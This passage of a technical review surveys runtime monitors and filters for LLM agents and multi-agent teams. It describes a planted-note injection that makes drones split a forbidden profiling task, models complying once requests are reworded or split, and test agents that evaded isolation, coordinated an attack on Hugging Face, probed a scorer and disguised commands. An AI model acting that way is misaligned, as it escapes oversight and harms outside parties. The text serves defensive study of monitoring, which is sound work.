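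The gain is smaller for strong models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the airline's rules in 30% of runs, but preventing those violations raised completion by only 1.5 percentage points, so most of the corrected runs must have failed for other reasons. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues didn't test AgentSpec or DynaGuard with the two commercial models, so it is unclear whether a simpler rule checker would be enough for a capable agent. All the agents tested date from 2025, and newer models may break fewer rules without a filter.

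The filter costs time. An average ordinary task took Qwen3-32B 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without it.

### What the rules leave out

Agent-C's formal rules don't always match the policy behind them. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formal condition that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so it would allow a refund to someone else's gift card, though the refund tool may still reject it.

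Consent is harder to capture because it exists only in the conversation. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that only records the customer's approval, and rules can require the agent to call it before a purchase or a change. These rules guarantee only that the agent recorded an approval. If the agent misreads a hesitant answer as a yes, it records an approval the customer didn't give, and the purchase goes through.

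The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data while Agent-C is running, which may not hold when other agents use the same database.

Language models may make writing the rules less of an obstacle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy into Agent-C's language, adding some redundant checks, and Qwen3-8B achieved the same scores with these rules as with the handwritten ones. This test covered only one policy and one agent, and equal scores don't prove that the two sets of rules are equivalent, since the tasks may not include the cases where they differ.

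### TRAC: labelling events and tracking what remains

Many relevant events do not correspond to a tool call. For example, a rule may require an agent to greet the customer warmly, or to mention a risk before recommending a product. Alamdari and colleagues handle such rules with TRAC, which labels each piece of text with the events that occurred. After every step, TRAC rewrites each rule to state only what remains to be done.

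The rule "at some point pick up the parcel, and later put it down" stays the same as long as neither event occurs. Once the label "picked up" appears, TRAC shortens the rule to "at some point put it down". When the parcel is then put down, nothing remains of the rule and it is satisfied. A prohibition such as "no shipping until payment" is also satisfied if payment comes first, but becomes false if shipping does.

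A security automaton could do the same job, but rewriting keeps each rule separate and readable. An operator can add or remove a rule during a run without rebuilding the monitor, and TRAC can report which rule the agent broke and at which step. The remaining rule can also go into the agent's prompt as a reminder.

With perfect labels, every violation that TRAC reports is real. TRAC can occasionally leave a rule open even when no continuation can still satisfy it, because rewriting doesn't always reveal a contradiction. Agent-C's solver checks for such contradictions explicitly. A variant of TRAC restarts the rule after a violation, so one mislabelled sentence doesn't end monitoring for the rest of the run.

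### Model judges and long gaps

An alternative is to give a language model the whole log and ask whether the agent broke a rule. Alamdari and colleagues compared such judges with TRAC on logs from three text-based simulations, in which agents delivered packages by truck, cooked meals and carried out science experiments. TRAC found violations more reliably, and even with a small model as labeller it outperformed the largest models used as judges. The comparison favours TRAC a little, because the correct answers came from TRAC's own monitor, run on perfect labels.

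The judges had trouble following the order of events. Their scores did not reliably improve when they also received perfect labels for every step, so recognising the events was not their main difficulty.

A second experiment isolated this ability with artificial logs. Each step described random features, such as a red oval alongside a deer, and the model had to say whether event A occurred and event B came later. Smaller models began to fail when A and B were about ten steps apart, and did little better than guessing at longer gaps. The strongest models remained accurate with gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but even their accuracy fell when the rule branched into 16 possible sequences, as the number of such rules rose to 20, and as each step contained more distracting details. Rewording the rules made no reliable difference.

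These models had no tools. A model that can write and run a short program could check the order mechanically, in effect building its own monitor. The named models in the auditing tests, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also much weaker than current ones, so accuracy may now fall at a different gap between steps. A program that compares two recorded step numbers, however, is equally accurate at any gap.

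TRAC's weak point is the labeller. Six models labelled 98 to 99% of events correctly in the science simulation and 87 to 99% in the cooking one, but only 77 to 79% in the truck simulation. If a rule depends on two labels and errors are independent, a labeller with 98% accuracy gets both right 96% of the time, while one with 78% accuracy does so only 61% of the time. In the truck simulation, the largest model was barely more accurate than the smallest, which suggests that the descriptions or the definitions of the labels caused the errors and that a stronger model wouldn't remove them.

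### Predicting and preventing a violation

An extension of TRAC estimates the risk of a violation within the next three steps. It has the agent write several possible continuations, checks each one against the rules, and counts how many end in a violation. If 4 of 10 do, the estimated risk is 40%. TRAC intervenes when the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold.

This method uses the agent's own behaviour in place of the missing dynamics model. The agent receives no new information from its environment while it writes the continuations, so the estimate shows what it would probably do if nothing unexpected happened. The sample can also miss rare violations. If 5% of continuations contain a violation, a sample of ten will include none of them about 60% of the time. If a violation becomes unavoidable five steps before it occurs, a three-step horizon is too short to reveal it in time.

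Alamdari and colleagues tried three interventions. In the first, the agent generates five outputs and TRAC selects the one with the fewest predicted violations. The second adds the remaining rule to the prompt in plain language and asks the model to check that it complies. The third replaces the output with one from a second copy of the model, which has instructions to follow the rules but none to complete the task. This copy resembles a backup controller, but nobody has verified it.

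Each method was run 40 times per setting, in versions of the same three simulations. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one intervention reduced the rate of violations, and the agents' task rewards did not fall significantly. The size of the reduction varied, and no intervention was best in every case, so a developer would have to find out which one suits a given agent. No intervention guarantees compliance, because all five outputs may break the rule, and a model that ignored an instruction the first time may ignore the reminder.

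### Learning safety from outcomes

Agent-C and TRAC both need someone to write down the events that matter. *From Refusal to Recovery* instead defines failure by its outcome, as a negative margin. For a shopping agent, the margin is the budget minus the cart total, so a $62 cart with a $50 budget has a margin of −12. For a driving agent, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The filter, ReGuard, learns which texts lead to a negative margin.

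It does this with the safety value function, computed by trial and error because a grid over all possible texts is out of the question. ReGuard's state z is an encoding of the recent text that the agent has seen and written. For every state and action it learns a value Q, which estimates the lowest margin that will follow if the agent takes this action and the recovery policy then does its best. Training brings Q into line with the equation

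Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·l(s′) + γ·min{ l(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }.

Here s′ is the next state of the world, l(s′) its margin, and z′ the next encoding. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes learning converge, but it also gives distant dangers less weight. Suppose a car will be 20 m from an obstacle after its next move, but even the best continuation has a value of −5. With γ = 0.9, Q is 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, and the filter intervenes. With γ = 0.5, Q is 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, and the filter lets the car drive into a situation it can't escape.

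At run time, ReGuard executes the base policy's action if its safety value is positive and otherwise uses the recovery policy. When the recovery must be a sentence, ReGuard adds the safety value to the original model's score for each next token, which produces text that is fluent and likely to lead to safety.

The text an agent has seen may be consistent with several states of the world, for instance if a description leaves out an obstacle. A strict filter would require an action to be safe in all of these states, as the local shields of Yang and Yoshida do. ReGuard instead uses a single estimate of the state.

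### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving simulation, a language model reads a description of the obstacles and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The following results show how well different guardrails drive when they choose every action themselves. ReGuard is a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
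|---|---|---|
| Sees the true positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on single actions, labelled by the guardrail that sees the true positions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on single actions, labelled by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, untrained for the task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard's performance is fairly close to that of the guardrail that is given the true positions, although ReGuard receives only text. It is weaker at monitoring than at driving. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed, because it overestimated its chance of recovering.

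The same ReGuard model then supervised three base models of increasing size without retraining, and in each case more runs reached the goal than with the alternatives. One alternative was a version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It had the fewest crashes, but only because the simulation let it stop the car instantly, which no moving car can do. Its success rate was no higher than without a guard. Even with a good recovery policy it helped little, because it raised the alarm when the next action would cause a crash, and by then steering often could not prevent one.

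The shopping test was much smaller, with only 8 starting carts. The agent had to bring an overfull cart below $50 by removing at most five items. Llama 3.1 8B removed items in an order that left expensive ones in the cart when time ran out. ReGuard succeeded with 7 carts, while Llama 3.1 8B and ReGuard's base model without the added training each succeeded with 5. GPT-4o also succeeded with 7, with no special training, so a capable general model may already plan well enough for a task this familiar.

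In the third setting, the filter can only advise a driver, played by Llama 3.1 8B. When ReGuard gave advice only at moments it classified as dangerous, the share of drives that reached the goal safely rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a second driver, which followed only urgent-sounding advice, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and 57.1% of drives still failed. ReGuard adapted its wording by describing the danger and writing the recommended action in capitals. It gave advice at 62% and 72% of time steps, so often that a human driver might soon ignore it. It also received the correct action from the guardrail that has access to the true positions, so this test measured how well ReGuard communicated advice, not whether it could work out the right action.

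The models in these experiments date from 2024, except GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Whatever the model's age, ReGuard's main requirement is a simulator that shows what each action leads to, and no such simulator exists for most office work. ReGuard also learns only one definition of failure, so a new kind of limit requires new training.

### The case for judging one action at a time

A reviewer can usually judge a single action, such as whether a refund goes to the right card, more easily than whether forty steps together serve a hidden purpose. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, relies on this. It rewards each of an agent's steps according to whether an overseer approves of it, not for what the step leads to much later. The agent therefore gets no reward for pursuing a long scheme whose purpose the overseer wouldn't recognise.

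How well this works depends on how far ahead the supervisor looks. Two of the guardrails in the table of driving results learned from judgements of single actions. The success rate was 81.9% when those judgements came from a guardrail that accounted for where each action would lead, and 44.4% when they came from an ordinary language model. The higher rate also exceeded that of ReGuard's own training on outcomes. Supervising single actions can therefore produce behaviour that is safe over many steps, as long as the supervisor considers what follows from each action.

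A filter that judges single actions can also stop a harmful one before it happens. If an agent tries to email a customer list to a stranger at step 3 of 10, a check before that step can block the email, whereas a review of the complete run finds the leak only after the email has been sent. Verdicts on single actions also show where a run went wrong, which helps with training.

StepGuard (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a guard model with four billion parameters that judges a proposed tool call before execution and can also judge a finished run. It judges each call using the user's request, the tool descriptions and everything that has happened so far, so it isn't a per-action check in the narrow sense.

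Real examples of agents doing harm are rare, so Zheng and colleagues generated their training data. They created a run in which the agent takes an unsafe step, then kept everything before that step and wrote two other endings. In one, the agent refuses, and in the other, it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. Because the histories are identical, the guard has to learn from the difference between the actions. They also created a harmless run that uses the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to classify a tool as unsafe in itself.

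The next table gives average accuracy on three collections of complete runs and two collections of single steps. The F1 score, in brackets, combines the share of unsafe cases that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Model | Complete runs | Single steps |
|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 83.0% (83.3) | 84.8% (84.1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% (84.4) | 81.3% (83.3) |
| TS-Guard, built for single steps | 71.5% (58.4) | 84.0% (79.9) |
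| AgentDoG, built mainly for complete runs | 74.1% (77.8) | 52.5% (61.1) |

StepGuard's two averages are almost equal, and GPT-5.4, a general model from March 2026, did slightly better on complete runs. This doesn't settle whether single steps are easier to judge, because the two columns come from different test collections. Scores also vary more between collections in the same column than between the columns. For example, StepGuard judged 95.7% of steps correctly in one collection and 73.8% in the other. By contrast, each of the two specialised guards did much better at the level its developers built it for.

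There is better evidence that labels for single steps are useful. When Zheng and colleagues added labels for intermediate steps to the training data without increasing its size, accuracy on complete runs rose from 80.4% to 83.8%.

### False alarms and slow harm

A guard that checks every action has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly blocks 2% of safe calls, a task with 30 calls has only a 55% chance of finishing without an interruption. After its first stage of training, StepGuard recognised 91.1% of unsafe cases but only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues then trained it further, giving more weight to whichever group it was currently judging less accurately. After this stage, it recognised 86.4% of unsafe cases and 78.4% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, agents under StepGuard completed 90.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 85.3% after the same training without the extra weight, while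 the share of successful attacks was 1.2% instead of 0.9%.

Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a similar collection with changing environments, StepGuard cut the average rate of successful attacks by 77.3%, from about 23% to 5.3%, and lowered task completion by 2.8 percentage points. The agent in these tests was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from April 2026. On AgentHarm, where the harmful requests come from the user, the score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks dropped much more than in the other tests, from 70.9% to 52.8%. No other guard in the comparison had a clearly better balance between the two. Zheng and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the guard, long workflows or teams of agents, and they offer no formal guarantee.

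Harm can build up over a long workflow, as it did with the shared budget. Suppose an agent exports customer records in batches of 100, each acceptable on its own. Monitoring sequences of actions, which OpenAI described in July 2026, can reveal such a pattern. How many records get out depends on when the sequence is reviewed. A monitor that examines it after every tenth call can't react before 1,000 records have left. A guard that checks the history before each call could stop the third batch, if it detects the pattern that early. If the operator had set a limit on the total, a filter that keeps a running count would stop the export at that limit.

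## Violations that no single agent commits

A guard that checks one agent's whole history could stop that agent from exporting a third batch of customer records. If ten agents export one batch each, every history contains a single acceptable export, but together the agents have exported 1,000 records. Only a monitor that combines the ten histories can detect this.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) studies such rules in a simulated reconnaissance team of three drones and a ground vehicle. On each vehicle, a language model plans what to observe and a conventional controller steers. The mission order forbids compiling a complete profile of a protected site without approval. An attacker plants a note among the documents that the planners read, telling the vehicles to divide the work. One vehicle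 then records the site's coordinates, and the others record images, communications equipment and access routes. Each of these actions is allowed on its own.

The study covers several rules that a single vehicle's record can't show to be broken:

| Rule for the team | What one vehicle's record shows | What the combined record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Radio emissions must stay under a collective limit | Emissions below the vehicle's own limit | A total above the collective limit |
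| At most k drones may be in a sensitive zone | One permitted entry | More than k drones inside |
| Nobody enters the zone before an authorisation | An entry | No earlier authorisation from anyone |
| No complete profile of the site without approval | One permitted fragment | All four fragments |

Brorholt and colleagues prove that separate local shields can enforce a team's rule if that rule consists of one rule for each agent. The limit on emissions doesn't have this form, but a designer can replace it with stricter rules that do. For example, four vehicles with a collective limit of 900 bytes can never exceed it if each may send at most 225. Similarly, the team can't complete the profile if no vehicle may record access routes. Like fixed speed limits for robots that must not collide, these stricter rules need no communication but forbid some harmless behaviour, such as one vehicle sending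 400 bytes while the others are silent.

Teams of language-model agents can also reveal private information by answering questions, even when each answer is permitted. For example, one agent confirms that an employee takes every second Thursday off, and another that the company's health plan pays a dialysis clinic on those days. Neither answer reveals that the employee is ill, but together they suggest it. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests scenarios like this, in which no agent can reveal the private fact alone. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instead treats privacy more like a budget, measuring how much information leaks along a chain of agents and bounding the total.

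### Three tiers of monitors

In the system of Kekatos and colleagues, each vehicle has a monitor for the rules that can be checked from its own record, such as its transmission limit and the sensors it may use. A squad monitor combines the reports of nearby vehicles and can, for instance, count the drones in a zone. The mission monitor combines the squads' reports.

In one test, six vehicles worked in two squads. The first squad collected coordinates, images and communications data, and the second collected access routes. Each squad's monitor correctly reported an incomplete profile. The mission monitor combined the two partial profiles, reported a violation, and listed the vehicles and events that contributed to it. Across the study, these lists matched the true contributors in all six violations for which the researchers had defined them.

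The combined check takes only 1.2 milliseconds for a simulated team of 1,000 vehicles. The attack is realistic in that actual language models produced the division of labour. In a separate experiment with seven planners, weaker open models followed the planted instructions. The strongest commercial models refused the undisguised request but complied when the attacker reworded it or split it into harmless-looking pieces.

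### A verdict with two values

The mission monitor depends on reports sent by radio, which an attacker can jam. If the report about the images never arrives, the combined record contains three fragments and looks like a harmless mission. A monitor that assumes a missing report means no violation would then clear a team that has broken the rule.

The verdict is therefore a pair (s, c), where s is "violation", "no violation" or "unknown", and c describes the evidence as sound, degraded, incomplete or unavailable, in descending order of quality. For a rule about several vehicles, c is the worst value among the contributing vehicles.

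The monitor can often detect that a report is missing, but it can't recover the contents. Reports carry consecutive numbers, so a jump from 6 to 8 reveals a gap. A clock at the mission centre ticks once a second even when no vehicle transmits, so the monitor can detect when a vehicle has been silent for too long. It can also detect reports that arrive out of order.

The monitor keeps a verdict of "no violation" only if the evidence is sound, and otherwise changes it to "unknown". It keeps a verdict of "violation" even when the evidence is incomplete, because missing reports can only add to a total or a count. If three vehicles have already sent 950 bytes against a limit of 900, a fourth report can't lower the total. An "unknown" can still become a violation when a silent vehicle reconnects and delivers its reports.

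This reasoning doesn't hold for every rule in the study. Kekatos and colleagues assume that later events can never cancel a violation of the profile and zone rules. But both rules make an exception for authorised actions, so if the network loses an authorisation, a permitted entry looks like a violation. The monitor should return "unknown" in that case too. They replayed a harmless mission with faults and got no false violations, but the faults they describe are a lost report about images and a jammed drone, not a lost authorisation.

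### Results with lost and jammed reports

The main experiment contains three incidents: the complete profile, the excess emissions and an unauthorised entry. Kekatos and colleagues ran it without faults, with one lost report, and with one drone jammed. They compared the full system with separate vehicle monitors and with a central monitor that has the combined record but doesn't check whether that record is complete. A false all-clear is an incident that a monitor reports as "no violation".

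| Monitor | No faults | One report lost | One drone jammed | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vehicle monitors | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Central monitor | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Evidence-aware monitor | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, 1 unknown | 1 of 3, 2 unknown | 0 |

The zeros in the first row follow from the design, since a vehicle's own monitor can't express these rules. *Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) reports that joint checks on three simulated robot arms detected 99.6% of anomalies, while a single-agent baseline detected 2.1%. A weak baseline may also explain part of that difference.

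The other two rows are more useful to compare. The central and evidence-aware monitors each detected six of the nine incidents, but where the central monitor wrongly reported no violation, the evidence-aware monitor reported "unknown". A commander who receives "unknown" can send another drone to look or postpone a decision.

The system's behaviour on harmless missions also matters, because a monitor that always returned "unknown" would have no false all-clears either. Without faults, the system raised no false alarm on an ordinary mission or on seven that resembled attacks, including one in which the team stopped after three of the four fragments. With faults, it returned "unknown" for some rules the team had followed. How often this would happen in the field depends on the radio conditions.

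Each source of evidence about missing reports proved necessary. Without the numbering, the monitor gave a false all-clear after the lost report, and without the clock it gave two under jamming. In 500 randomised missions with one lost report each, the central monitor cleared every violation and the evidence-aware one cleared none. The results are all-or-nothing because the profile needs all four fragments, so losing any one hides it. Kekatos and colleagues describe their experiments as controlled tests of the design, not as measurements of accuracy in operation.

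Two kinds of attack remain difficult to detect. In the first, vehicles report less than they send. When four vehicles reported 800 bytes but had sent 1,200, the monitor detected the excess only with the help of an independent radio receiver. In the second, the attacker works slowly. If the monitor checks only the past hour and the four fragments are collected 25 minutes apart, the collection takes 75 minutes, so the monitor never sees all four together. Checking the whole mission solves this unless the attacker spreads the fragments over several missions.

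### The divided budget

Another experiment varies how many vehicles share a transmission of 1,200 bytes. Each vehicle may send up to 500 bytes, and the team may send up to 900 in total. The last column of the table, which is not from the study, gives the payloads that would get through if a filter applied both limits to transmissions in order of arrival and could shorten them.

| Vehicles | Bytes each | Vehicle monitors | Mission monitor | Bytes sent with a filter |
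|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | Violation | Violation | 500, 400 |
| 3 | 400 | No violation | Violation | 400, 400, 100 |
| 4 | 300 | No violation | Violation | 300, 300, 300, 0 |
| 6 | 200 | No violation | Violation | 200, 200, 200, 200, 100, 0 |

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that both limits constrain the attacker. In this example, though, the collective limit alone catches every split, because the total is always 1,200 bytes. The local limit matters when the mission monitor is missing reports. If one of four vehicles is jammed, the monitor counts 900 bytes, which is exactly the limit, so it reports no violation.

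### From detection to correction

The system detects violations but doesn't correct them. The mission monitor reports a complete profile as soon as the fourth fragment arrives, but by then the team already has the profile. To prevent the violation, each vehicle would have to request permission and wait for the answer before collecting or transmitting anything.

*Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for assigning work to robots. A language model or another planner may propose an assignment, but only a fixed program can put it into effect. The program checks proposals against a shared record of the robots' tasks, energy and reserved equipment, then commits the lowest-cost valid one in a single indivisible operation. If no proposal passes, the team takes on no new work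 in that cycle. After a breakdown, the planner may change only the tasks that depend on the affected one, so the other robots can carry on.

The delay would be small as long as the network works. Kekatos and colleagues measured a median of 3.7 milliseconds from an event to the mission verdict, and 42 milliseconds on a link that dropped 10% of messages. A filter would also have to send an answer back, which might double these times, but the planners make decisions on a timescale of seconds.

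Deciding which agent to stop is harder. As with the shared budget, a filter that works in order of arrival stops whichever agent comes last. The vehicle that completes the profile may have had no part in starting the plan. The monitor's list of contributors doesn't settle which one to stop, because it includes all four vehicles. In the example, the first drone retrieved the planted note. If the note stays in its documents, the planners may propose the missing fragment again.

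The designer can instead give each intervention a cost. *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Bharadwaj, Topcu and colleagues, 2019) computes shields that correct a team at the lowest cost. For the reconnaissance team, suppose that losing the images would cost the legitimate mission 5, the coordinates 4, the access routes 3 and the communications data 1. The filter should then block the communications data. But if a drone collects the communications data first, the filter would have to block it before any other fragment exists, and would also block it in every harmless mission that needs it. If the filter waits until a violation is imminent, it can block only what is left, perhaps the images at a cost of 5.

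A shield that minimizes the penalty for interfering also tends to block the same agent every time. In *Shield Synthesis for AI*, Könighofer (2019) therefore distinguishes fair shields, which don't keep interfering with one agent. Over four missions, fairness raises the total penalty from 4, when the shield always blocks the communications data, to 1 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 13, when it blocks each fragment once.

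If one organisation owns all the agents, it bears the loss whichever agent the filter stops. With several owners, the company whose agent comes last loses its transmission because others have used up the budget. Alechina, Logan and Perelli, in *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*, distinguish the operator's cost of enforcing a rule from the users' cost of complying with it. They point out that users may avoid the system altogether if the cost of compliance is too high.

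Agents can also be corrected without a central filter. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) gives each agent its own enforcer, which needs no information about the whole system. It proves that the maximum deviation from the agents' original behaviour grows only in proportion to the number of agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* compares two defences against leaks of private information. In the first, each agent works out what the questioner may be trying to infer and decides alone whether to answer. In the second, the agents decide together. The first defence reduced leaks but made the agents less useful for harmless questions, while the joint decision gave a better balance between privacy and usefulness. This is probably because an agent deciding alone doesn't know what the others will reveal, so it has to refuse more often.

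### Acting on an unknown verdict

A monitor can return "unknown" when reports are missing, but a filter still has to pass or block the next action. If it passes the action, jamming can hide a violation, and if it blocks everything, an attacker can halt the whole mission by jamming one drone. Tang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't resolve this problem, because it assumes that the shared record never makes the situation look better than it is.

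One way to satisfy that assumption is to count the worst that a silent vehicle may have done. For emissions, this means counting its full local limit of 500 bytes, which uses up more than half of the team's 900 even if the vehicle sent nothing. Smaller advance allowances reduce this loss. Suppose each of the four vehicles may send 150 bytes without asking, and the mission centre keeps the other 300 to distribute on request. A filter on each vehicle enforces its allowance, so a jammed vehicle can send no more than the centre has set aside for it, and the total stays within 900. At worst, 150 bytes per silent vehicle go unused.

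The other rules need similar precautions. The filter must treat a drone that stops reporting inside the sensitive zone as still inside. For the profile, the vehicles that may act without asking should together hold permission for at most three of the four fragments. A rule about the order of events is simpler, since the filter can refuse entry until the authorisation arrives.

The filter also needs a timeout after which it treats a vehicle as silent. In simulations with irregular radio delays, Kekatos and colleagues found that a 2-second timeout produced about 2.9 false reports of silence per mission, and a 5-second timeout about 0.5. A 10-second timeout produced none, but the monitor took about 9 seconds to detect jamming. They prefer 5 seconds for their monitor. For a filter, a false report can cause an unnecessary halt, so 10 seconds may be better if advance allowances keep the team within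 its limits until the filter detects the silence.

### SupervisorAgent

Some software already intervenes in teams of language-model agents at run time, but mainly to save computation. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SupervisorAgent, a language model that reviews selected steps of other agents. A simple program calls it after an error, after several identical tool calls in a row, at regular intervals, or when a tool returns more than 3,000 characters. SupervisorAgent can let the agent continue, add a hint to the tool's result, replace the result with a corrected or shorter version, or have another agent check the facts.

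On GAIA, a collection of questions that require research and tool use, a team based on GPT-4.1 answered 50.91% correctly with or without SupervisorAgent. With it, the team used 29.68% fewer tokens, even counting SupervisorAgent's own. Tasks took 37% longer on average, which added less than a minute and a half. About half the saving in tokens came from shortening long results, since the saving fell to 15.96% without this function. Without error correction or hints, the team answered about four or five fewer questions correctly, a difference that could be due to chance.

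SupervisorAgent changes what agents read after a step but doesn't block the step, so it isn't a supervisory filter in the sense used here. When judging inefficient behaviour, it receives a record of the whole team's actions, which a monitor for collective rules would also need. But none of its triggers is designed to detect violations of those rules. In the reconnaissance example, each vehicle successfully carries out one action and doesn't repeat it, so only a routine check or a long result might prompt a review.

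A supervisor that edits results can also remove evidence. Lin and colleagues found that shortening web pages too aggressively hurt performance, because agents relied on seemingly useless details such as page structure. A shortened result might also omit an authorisation or the source of a planted instruction, so a monitor running alongside the supervisor should use the original logs.

### The Hugging Face incident

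In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service, and around 700 took part in the attack. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

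Together, the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would give the others information. METR concludes that the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Unlike in the reconnaissance case, where every vehicle obeyed its own rules, many actions here were violations in themselves, and some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A monitor for a single agent could in principle have flagged these actions. Showing how the agents divided the work and how large the operation had become required the combined record.

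Parts of that record existed early on, but nobody put them together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of these signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim about its own product after the investigation had shown what to look for, and someone would still have had to respond to the alert.

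It would also have been hard to decide which agents to stop. One agent did much of the coordinating. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that originated with it. But it had taken over from an earlier agent, and others passed on assignments of their own. Removing the channel had no lasting effect either. OpenAI's rebuild of the shared service after the outage erased the agents' messages, but by 8 July they had a new way to communicate. Stopping every agent would also have stopped those that refused to join the attack, though in an internal test that would have caused little more than a delay.

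OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An unresolved alert therefore stops the activity, as it would with a filter that blocks when the verdict is "unknown". However, at the average rate during the incident, the agents would have exchanged about 280 messages and files in those 30 minutes.

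The evidence about the incident is incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the period the outside investigators could examine. METR lacked data on a small share of the relevant activity and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. Kekatos and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that a manipulated planner can't falsify its vehicle's reports. In their terms, the verdict on the incident would be a violation with incomplete evidence.

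After the incident, OpenAI ran auto-review, a control it uses in its products, on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But this test doesn't show whether a filter would have prevented the attack, because we don't know what the agents would have done after being blocked. The agents also used routes that OpenAI hadn't foreseen, and a filter can block only the actions that pass through it.

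## Limits set by what the filter does not know

A filter can also misjudge the actions that do pass through it. When the robot with a backup plan began to brake, it was 2.2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. Brakes that deliver 1 m/s² stop it in 2 m. If they delivered 10% less, it would need 2.22 m and hit the wall, even though the filter had checked the plan correctly. In that case the filter lacks accurate information about the dynamics. It may also lack information about the current state, the other agents' policies, or what the rule should require.

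More data helps most with the dynamics. Suppose braking deceleration varies from one stop to the next with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². After 100 test stops, engineers can estimate its average to within about 0.01 m/s². Researchers use the term "epistemic" for uncertainty that such data can remove. More test stops do not reduce the variation between stops, and tests on a dry floor are a poor guide to braking on a wet one.

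A filter can use past readings to estimate how far off a position sensor usually is, but it needs a new reading to tell where a drone is now, and that reading also contains an error. Records of the other agents' behaviour help only while those agents keep behaving the same way. A software update, or a planted note like the one in the reconnaissance study, can change that behaviour suddenly.

The formal refund rule used with Agent-C had a gap that would have allowed a refund to another customer's gift card. A large log of refunds might reveal such cases, but someone at the shop still has to decide whether to forbid them.

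### How small errors add up

Suppose ten agents make 1,000 decisions each, and each decision carries an independent 0.1% chance that an unsafe action gets through. On average, ten unsafe actions will get through over the 10,000 decisions. The probability that none do is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

A designer who wants at most a 1% risk over a run of 10,000 decisions can use the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their chances. Dividing 1% by 10,000 gives a permitted risk of one in a million per decision.

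The union bound holds whether or not the misses are independent. If they all came from one faulty assumption that applied in one run out of 1,000, the average would still be ten misses per run, but all 10,000 misses would occur in that one run.

Such a low rate is hard to confirm by testing. To be 95% confident that misses are rarer than one in a million, engineers need about three million independent decisions without a miss, or 300 complete runs.

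False alarms add up in the same way. If the filter wrongly stops 1% of safe steps, it interrupts about 63% of safe runs with 100 steps. Reducing misses usually increases false alarms. Suppose a sensor measures the gap between two robots with normally distributed error (standard deviation 10 cm), and the filter intervenes when the reading falls below a threshold.

| Chance of missing a contact | Threshold | False alarms per step at a true gap of 60 cm | Interrupted runs of 100 steps at that gap |
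|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31 cm | 0.2% | 17% |
| One in a million | 48 cm | 11% | Nearly all |

A better sensor would reduce both errors. With a given sensor, the designer can only choose between them.

### Margins for errors of known size

A worst-case margin, also called a robust margin, covers every error up to a fixed bound. If the sensor can be wrong by at most 30 cm, any reading above 30 cm rules out contact. The filter that doubled the robot's distance from the wall to allow for a wet floor used this kind of margin. The guarantee doesn't weaken over a long run, because there are no small probabilities of failure to add up.

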